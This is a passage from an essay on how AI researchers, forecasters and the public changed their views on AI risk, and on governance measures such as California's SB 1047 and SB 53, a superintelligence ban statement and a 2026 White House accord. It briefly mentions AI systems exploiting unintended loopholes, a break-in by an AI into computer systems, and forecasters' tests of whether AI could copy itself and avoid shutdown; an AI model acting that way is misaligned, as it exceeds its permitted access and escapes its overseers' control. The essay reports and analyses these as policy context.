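Aaronson and Borretti explained their changes of mind at length, but most people who follow AI publish nothing when they change theirs. Croxton (2026) used an admission of error, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, as the headline for a report that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Because journalists treat such an admission as news, but not a researcher's unchanged opinion, press reports can't show how common changes of mind are.

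A survey's result can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40% of the researchers at two conferences expect human-level AI by 2050, and 60% of those at other conferences do. A survey of the first group gives 40%, and a later survey drawn equally from both groups gives 50%. Changing the questions can also change the result. To rule out both explanations, researchers have to ask the same people the same question twice, and few of the best-known surveys do that.

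### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The table combines results from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 survey. Each date is the year by which researchers, taken together, gave the event a 50% chance of happening.

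| Survey | Researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | Machines could do every occupation | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (2059 in the first analysis) | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The researchers' forecast date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in those years. AI Impacts wrote that the expected wait had fallen by about eight years, from 45 to 37, but six of those eight years had simply passed. In the next survey, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date moved 13 years earlier. Hinton and Bengio changed their forecasts in the same months, so the releases are a likely cause. But Grace's team also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and some of the shift may come from the new respondents.

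The wording of the question changed the answers more than the year of ChatGPT did. The 2023 respondents put the second milestone 69 years after the first, even though a machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. That gap is five times as large as the 13-year shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites it as evidence that wording strongly affects the answers. The review also warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Comparing answers to the same question is therefore more informative than the exact years, which mean little.

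The estimates of danger did not change by this measure. The question asks about the long-run effects of advanced AI whenever it arrives, so someone can expect it 13 years sooner and think it just as likely to turn out well, though having less time to prepare ought to make them somewhat less optimistic. A median can also hide changes when people answer in round numbers. If 40 researchers out of 100 answer below 5%, 25 answer exactly 5% and 35 answer above it, ten of those who answered 5% could switch to 50% without changing the median. The mean in 2023 was 9%, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that several differently worded questions about extinction or a similar disaster also had a median of 5%, and that one had a median of 10%.

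Few of these researchers were as sure as the public debate suggests. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59% saw at least a 5% chance of extremely good outcomes. People with such mixed views can revise an estimate without switching sides, which may make updating easier for them than for critics with a public position.

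In the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the kind on the Clay Institute's list. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median estimate as about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to one such problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, surprising the people who build these systems as much as it surprised skeptics.

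*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that by November 2026 more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one question was about a policy and the other was about which speed felt most hopeful, and different people answered them. Opinion probably moved toward caution, since the break-in and the mathematical proofs came between the two surveys, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

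### Skeptical and worried forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk of human extinction from AI. The institute brought together 11 experts on AI who were worried about it and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. The two groups read each other's arguments, debated them and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement.

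The participants barely changed their estimates. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the median skeptic's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether, by 2030, outside evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the groups.

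Bayes' rule can explain this without assuming that either side is stubborn. Suppose some new evidence is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The skeptics should then raise their estimate from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the worried group from 20% to about 71%. Both groups would be updating correctly, yet the gap between them would grow from 20 percentage points to 70. To bring the skeptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. A skeptic who starts with a very low estimate can therefore update fully after a frightening event and still seem unmoved.

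The two sides were much closer when asked about the next thousand years. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong, which makes their forecasts of the pace of progress worth checking.

The institute could check some forecasts because it ran a larger tournament in 2022, in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. Both groups underestimated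 progress, but the experts, who were also more worried about extinction, were more accurate.

This doesn't prove safety advocates right about extinction. Across all the short-term questions, the institute found no clear relationship between how accurate people were and how much danger they saw. A correct forecast about an Olympiad is also little evidence about whether people can control an AI that wins one. But skeptics who gave a low estimate of the risk because they expected slow progress have lost part of their reason for it and should now give a higher one.

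### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project avoids some of the problems of one-off surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. A panel lets researchers track individuals' views over time, as AI Futures Project does by publishing each change in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines.

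The panel's first results were moderate. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts expected AI to be the "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, and to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. Most did not expect superintelligence by then. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prizewinning novels and outcompetes any software engineer, and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

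A commenter objected that the institute had probably misreported this result. The survey had asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance of happening. If a later survey asked for the probability directly, the answers might change a great deal even if no one had learned anything new.

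Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026.

| What the panel forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
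| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on the size of the economy and employment | Most: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He estimated that anything they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. These findings support Todd's own argument, made in March 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also admitted to underestimating the progress in mathematics, which he had given only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

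The misses in the table are closer to one large mistake than to several separate ones, because people who underestimate how fast AI improves in general will be wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue together. The forecasts about the wider economy held up better, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion would predict, although businesses also started using AI for work tasks a little faster than the panel expected.

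Todd gave two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends. He had also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. A score that doubles from 2% to 4% may next double to 8%. After four doublings it reaches 32%, while someone who adds two points each time would expect only 10%. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. This is good evidence of updating, because he had recorded the earlier forecasts and could explain what was wrong with his method.

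He also recalls that in July 2025 Marcus called a forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, "pure fantasy". Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee the coming progress in mathematics. Marcus's praise for the Riemann proof sixteen months later would have been a fuller concession if he had mentioned that remark.

In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that, in forecasting politics and society, even the strongest AI models "still can’t compete with the best human forecasters". He quoted that sentence in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), so readers can see exactly what he used to think. He said it had probably been true at the time, but he no longer accepted his reason for it, which was that language models could not produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Their solutions to open mathematical problems had convinced him otherwise. He now works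 with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he had little to lose by changing his mind.

### The American public

The clearest sudden change in public opinion came in 2023. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in August 2023. It stayed near that level, at 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

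Almost all of the change therefore happened within eight months. Pew ran its December 2022 poll about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had tried it. GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came before the next poll. Pew's figures can't show whether people reacted to the technology or to prominent people's warnings about it, though Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that even five alarming headlines can shift some opinions a little. Models kept improving over the next two years, but the answers barely changed, so they give no evidence that Americans were learning from each new release.

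Polls can show different trends depending on what they ask. In polls by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in both 2024 and 2025. In the same period, Pew found people just as concerned as before. Both results can be true, since someone can come to find AI useful and still worry about where it is going. But a writer can easily cite only the poll that supports their view of whether the public has calmed down.

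Polls from 2026 show widespread worry about AI, but their questions differ, so they don't show how much of it the summer's events added. Quinnipiac found most Americans concerned in March, before the July break-in. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow.

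The surveys do help with one explanation, the political loyalty that Kahan studied. Ortutay and Sanders write that in October people in both parties were concerned about the speed of AI, and few Americans thought either party was better at handling it. About eight in ten adults also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Party loyalty can't explain a worry that both parties share, but this might change if one party adopted the issue as its own. A later poll would then show people changing their answers without any new evidence about AI.

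### What Reddit users said after each release

Polls are too infrequent to show how opinions change in the days after a release. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied people who comment on AI all the time, using 668,063 posts written between October 2022 and December 2025 on 20 Reddit forums about AI products. A language model identified which systems each post mentioned and classified posts about a single system as positive, neutral or negative. On 150 posts that people had also labeled, the model agreed well with the majority of the human labelers. The study then compared posts from equal periods before and after each new model's release.

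| | Period | Negative posts | Positive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long run | Late 2022 to late 2025 | 27% to 46% | Little change |
| Anthropic, long run | Late 2023 to late 2025 | 49% to 27% | 20% to 35% |
| GPT-5 | Before and after release | +10.3 points | −3.5 points |
| Claude 4 | Before and after release | −10.5 points | +5.3 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | Before and after release | +16.0 points | −8.1 points |

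Sentiment toward OpenAI worsened mostly through a slow drift. The share of negative posts rose by about 0.12 percentage points a week, which over three years accounts for nearly the entire increase from 27% to 46%. It rose steadily, for example, in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when OpenAI released no new flagship model. On average, sentiment improved slightly after releases, with the share of positive posts rising 0.9 points and the share of negative posts falling 0.5 points. GPT-5 was an exception and caused a sudden jump in negative posts, which its successor, GPT-5.1, partly reversed.

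These figures measure how people felt about products, often for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs about AI. After GPT-5 came out, many of the new complaints came from people who valued GPT-4o, some as a companion, and were upset to lose it. DeepSeek's r1 had the worst reception in the study, largely because heavy demand caused errors and downtime. Many who did get access admired what it could do for the price. People liked Claude 4 mainly because it arrived with Claude Code, a coding agent that had previously had a waiting list. It is therefore a mistake for capability skeptics to cite angry posts about ChatGPT as evidence that AI has stalled, or for optimists to cite programmers' delight as evidence that people feel safe.

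The people posting also changed. The researchers found 119 posts about DeepSeek alone from the period before r1's release and 2,253 from the period after it. Newcomers could have produced the whole shift even if everyone who wrote the first 119 posts kept the same opinion. Something similar may have happened more slowly with OpenAI, as its forums filled with ordinary customers who had bills and deadlines. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that Reddit's users are not typical of the public and that AI may have written some of the posts. Their data end in December 2025, before the events that changed Aaronson's mind.

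### Before and after a talk on extinction

One small study asked the same people the same question twice. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

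The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people kept their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
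| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly what the rule of conserved evidence predicts. An argument can change an estimate only if the listener had not already taken it into account, and people who had followed the debate for years had heard most of Soares's case. They may even have learned more from Kestin's objections, one of which was that language models might understand human values better because they train on human writing. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be due to chance.

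The newcomers' shift is harder to interpret. They also became more confident in their answers, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of genuine belief updating. But a persuasive speaker and an approving crowd could have the same effect even if the argument were bad. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The comparison leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present, including 40 who answered only the first survey. It would also leave out anyone who disliked the talk enough to leave early.

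AI did not change during that hour, so the audience was responding to the arguments and to the people around them. Giving the same people the same survey again after the July break-in would have separated the effect of an event from the effect of a speaker.

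## What changing arguments mean for agreement on AI governance

Worried and skeptical forecasters spent part of 2023 trying to understand each other's views on AI, and their estimates of the danger barely changed. Lawmakers who wait for critics to agree about AI may therefore wait a very long time. But people can support the same measure for different reasons, much as Newport and safety advocates both want outsiders to restrain AI companies.

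### Which measures depend on beliefs about AI

Someone who weighs costs and benefits should support a measure if:

d + p × b > c

Here *c* is the measure's cost, *d* is its benefit even if AI never threatens anyone's survival, *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, and *b* is the measure's benefit if a catastrophe would otherwise happen.

Suppose that making companies report incidents does 1 unit of harm and 2 units of everyday good, for example by exposing faulty products. Reporting is then worthwhile however likely a catastrophe is. Suppose also that a pause in AI development does 100 units of harm and 5 units of everyday good, plus another 1,000 units of good if a catastrophe is coming. The median worried forecaster, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, should value the pause at 205 units and support it. The median skeptic, who put it at 0.12%, should value the pause at about 6 units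 and oppose it. With these invented numbers, the pause makes sense only to people who put the chance above 9.5%.

| Measure | Reasons for supporting it | What supporters still have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Early warning of lost control; a public record of harm; proof that products are unreliable | What counts as an incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees see dangers first; workers need protection from powerful employers | Very little |
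| Outside audits | Finding dangerous abilities, bias or false advertising | What auditors test, and who pays them |
| Liability | Deterring recklessness; compensating victims | What counts as reasonable care |
| A pause | Mainly that stronger systems would soon be dangerous | Which systems are too strong, and when to resume |
| A ban on superintelligence | Mainly that it is possible and may be uncontrollable | What it is, and how close anyone is to building it |
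| A federal override of state laws | Mainly that state laws do more harm than good | Whether federal rules are an adequate replacement |

The formula leaves out who pays. A liability law requires no forecast, and a company that is sure its product is safe should expect to pay little under it. The company may still fight the law to avoid lawsuits, and better evidence about AI would not resolve that conflict of interests.

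How much a federal override of state AI laws matters to people depends on how fast they expect AI to advance. In the summer of 2025, the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill after opponents argued that it would endanger children online, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. In 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members drafted a compromise, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The consulting firm EY reports that it would require outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that, in return, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate their use. Three years is a short time to someone who expects AI to spread slowly over decades, but it includes the most important years for someone who expects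 AI to take over AI research in 2027.

### Agreement without a shared reason

In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept a rule without agreeing on why it is right. In one of his examples, people can all vote for the same law protecting endangered species even though some think humans owe something to nature itself, while others want stable ecosystems or hope to find new medicines in obscure plants.

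Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*. They proposed that researchers worried about near-term problems and those worried about long-term ones cooperate on selected policies while keeping their different views. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they also argued that earlier communities of experts had influenced policy through this kind of cooperation.

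People can keep supporting such an agreement after they change their minds about AI. A safety advocate who comes to expect advanced AI later, or a skeptic who decides that the models work after all, can still support audits. But if nobody's support depends on the evidence, no result will prompt them to drop a rule that isn't working.

People also have to tolerate each other's reasons, and in 2023 they often did not. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the stochastic parrots paper, shared some of the pause letter's demands and could have campaigned for them with its writers, but they thought the letter's alarm was itself harmful.

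The more serious objection is that such agreements break down when a rule needs a threshold. In the formula, a stricter rule costs more, and once the cost exceeds the everyday benefits, supporters have to agree about the danger to justify the rule. It is easier to agree that companies should test dangerous models than to agree on which models are dangerous and what should happen to those that fail.

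### California's two bills

California tried twice to regulate the most advanced models, and the bills' different outcomes are the best available test of this objection. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the thresholds in the first bill, SB 1047, as a cost of $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations. The second bill, SB 53, also used the 10²⁶ figure.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
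|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Submit safety plans to the attorney general; be able to shut models down; face liability for harm | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents; protect whistleblowers |
| Supporters | The Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously | Anthropic, Encode, more than 20 technology and youth safety groups, Economic Security Project |
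| Opponents | OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi, much of Silicon Valley | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Silicon Valley Leadership Group |
| Outcome | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Signed September 29, 2025 |

The first bill was popular with legislators, passing the State Assembly 49 to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). It aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024), and would have let the attorney general hold developers liable (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

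In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected to regulating models by their size and cost, because a small, specialized model could be just as dangerous and a large one might do only basic tasks. The two men agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe, but that was not enough for the bill to become law.

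The threshold was probably only part of the reason for the veto, though, since Newsom signed a bill with the same computing threshold, SB 53, a year later. The main difference was that SB 53 dropped the liability rule and the shutdown requirement for companies that crossed the threshold, and mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* makes much the same point in its title. People apparently tolerate a crude threshold when it places few obligations on the companies that cross it.

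Supporters of SB 53 backed it for different reasons. The youth groups compared AI with social media and said earlier safeguards might have protected children. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) praised the law's plan for a public computing cluster, which would give researchers access to expensive equipment. Anthropic said the law would create "real accountability". It already published a safety framework, so complying would require little extra work, and its rivals would have to publish one too. Meta called the law a positive step when Newsom signed it, but Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) counts Anthropic as the only major AI company that had publicly supported the bill. This looks like an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the supporters' interests converged more than their beliefs.

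No dramatic event preceded SB 53, which Newsom signed less than two months after GPT-5's disappointing release, when some officials in Washington were saying that fears of AGI had been wrong. The law grew out of a report by experts Newsom had convened after the veto. According to KQED, the experts noted that AI systems had found loopholes their programmers did not intend, but this was a modest finding compared with what happened the next July.

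A disclosure law also postpones some disagreements, because somebody has to decide which incidents are "critical". That decision can matter greatly, since OpenAI made public only about a third of the incidents it reported to California's investigators.

### The call to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton, the former Trump aide Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Stephen Fry among the first signers. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

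Bannon and Rice could both sign the proposed ban on superintelligence without having to agree about AI, because the sentence they signed specifies no agency, penalty or test for deciding when a company has started to build a superintelligence. Signers could even disagree about whether it was a ban. The Daily Beast quotes Stuart Russell calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Prince Harry, who also signed, wrote that AI should serve humanity and not replace it, so his objection went beyond unsafe AI.

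The disagreement would return as soon as somebody tried to enforce the ban. Ending the ban depends on a scientific consensus, but informed forecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction differ by a factor of more than 100. If that gap persists, the ban could become permanent, and many people who would accept a safety rule do not want a permanent ban.

The statement shows that people with very different politics share a worry. It does not show that their beliefs converged, because people could sign it easily and without changing their opinions. The statement also did not follow any new demonstration of AI's power.

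### What two opposing teams agreed on

The teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, by then standard opponents in the debate about the pace of AI, made a more demanding attempt at agreement. At a two-day workshop held by the Georgetown research center CSET in July 2025, members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought together five authors from the two teams and drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

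Its eleven points include predictions and policies. Everyone agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that no one had solved alignment, and that current systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They wanted independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also thought that rapid, secret AI progress inside a company would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence.

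The two teams still disagreed about the most important question. The *AI 2027* team had written in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI would probably begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made a real concession by accepting a test of their theory, which had seemed hard to refute. They wrote that if somebody developed "strong AGI" and put it to use within ten years, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

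Some beliefs had moved closer together before the essay appeared. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, and Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035. But the teams mostly discovered that they already agreed about the near future.

That agreement about the near future did not last long. Both teams thought AI might master existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, even ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered in September 2026. They also expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. OpenAI's October proofs make that forecast look much too cautious, at least if mathematics counts as science. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since moved their forecasts much earlier. The shared policies have held up better than the forecasts because both teams chose measures that made sense however fast AI improved.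 Audits, for example, are just as useful when a forecast proves wrong, and may be more useful.

### From light regulation to the White House accord

In 2025 the White House was reluctant to regulate AI. Sacks declared the "Doomer narratives" wrong that August, and in December President Trump ordered his staff to develop a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Within a month, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let officials test new models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports.

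Trump followed this with an executive order on June 2. Under it, companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models before releasing them to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, explains that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of early access, some industry officials wanted 14, and the final version allowed 30. Companies and officials could negotiate this number without agreeing about how dangerous the models were. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

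The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the program "voluntary" in name only. The think tank, a frequent critic of Trump, accepts that an administration might have good reason to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that Congress never authorized the system and that the government has not published the rules.

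Officials began to restrict models only after Anthropic showed what Mythos could do, which suggests that they learned something from it. But the administration had been fighting Anthropic over military contracts since February, so it may also have wanted power over a company it disliked. Its treatment of OpenAI suggests that this was not its only motive. Trump's public opinions changed less than his actions, and in September he was still telling reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

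They agreed to do so on September 29, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord has nothing to do with the ban proposed in 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into computer systems they should not enter.
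- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The wording about computer systems followed months of incidents, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. But the companies' interests explain the form of the accord at least as well as the incidents do. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought of the accord and circulated the draft. The accord included no penalties or dates. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, describes industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress, which gave them a reason to show they could regulate themselves. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the White House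 lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but did not sign it.

The signers and their allies disagreed about what the accord had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who called it only "a start", with Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the accord alongside a new campaign for an international agreement to slow AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026), so at least some safety advocates did not think the accord was enough.

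In December each company agreed to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. These dates make the accord easier to check, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date requires the auditors to finish. A company could meet every December deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

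### Commitments that wait for a capability

One way to get stricter rules without agreement today is for companies or governments to name a capability and promise to act if an AI system acquires it. Skeptics can accept such a promise because they think this is unlikely to happen, and safety advocates can accept it because they think it is likely.

The earlier numbers show why this could work. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.12% and thinks one could happen only if AI learned to copy itself and avoid shutdown, which the skeptic gives a 1% chance. If AI did learn this, the skeptic's estimate for catastrophe should rise to 12% (0.12% ÷ 1%). That is above the 9.5% at which the pause becomes worthwhile, so the skeptic should oppose a pause now but support one if AI learns to do this.

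The June order uses a simple trigger of this kind. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) explains that officials assess a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide whether the early-access program covers it. This partly meets Newsom's objection to SB 1047, because a small model that is good at hacking could qualify. But the order was written after Mythos, so its trigger naturally targets similar models.

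People can also disagree about whether the event has happened. If a law had been written to take effect when a model reached 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have triggered it in one test harness but not in the other. Marcus judged his bet with Brundage by a stricter standard than its terms required. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would have a much stronger reason than he did to read a law's terms in their own favor.

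The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. At that pace, a trigger that only starts a long process of writing rules would be useless, so governments would have to write the rules beforehand, while skeptics still think they are unnecessary.

### Who announces the results

Triggers work only if people trust whoever announces that a model has reached one. A company's own warnings look like marketing to skeptics, so some critics and safety advocates want an independent body to test models and publish the results. American car safety works roughly this way, with a federal agency that crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

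The American agency for AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), shows how fragile such independence can be. It is part of the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and the White House has asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House.

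The center's findings won't settle arguments between critics if it can't publish bad news about a company the president favors, or good news about one he is fighting. This is true even if closer ties to the president would bring the center more money and influence, as some people think they could.

Private auditors have a different weakness, because the companies they audit choose them, pay them and control what they see. METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually informative, yet both companies could redact parts of them. The House draft would create independent verification organizations to do this work. Transformer reports that the draft's current text would not force companies to follow these organizations' recommendations, although an aide to one of the sponsors said the bill they planned to introduce would. Binding recommendations would give the verifiers the final word and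 make choosing them much more contentious.

An independent body can determine whether a model broke into a test network, but critics who accept the result may still disagree about what it implies and how worried people should be.

### The case for open disagreement

Critics may help lawmakers more by keeping their disagreements clear than by seeking consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that a middle ground between their view and the one in *AI 2027* is hard to find. An average of the two can be worse than either. The midpoint of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which would be just enough to justify the pause in the earlier example, but neither group believes that number. A lawmaker who sees only the average doesn't learn that the decision depends on which group is right.

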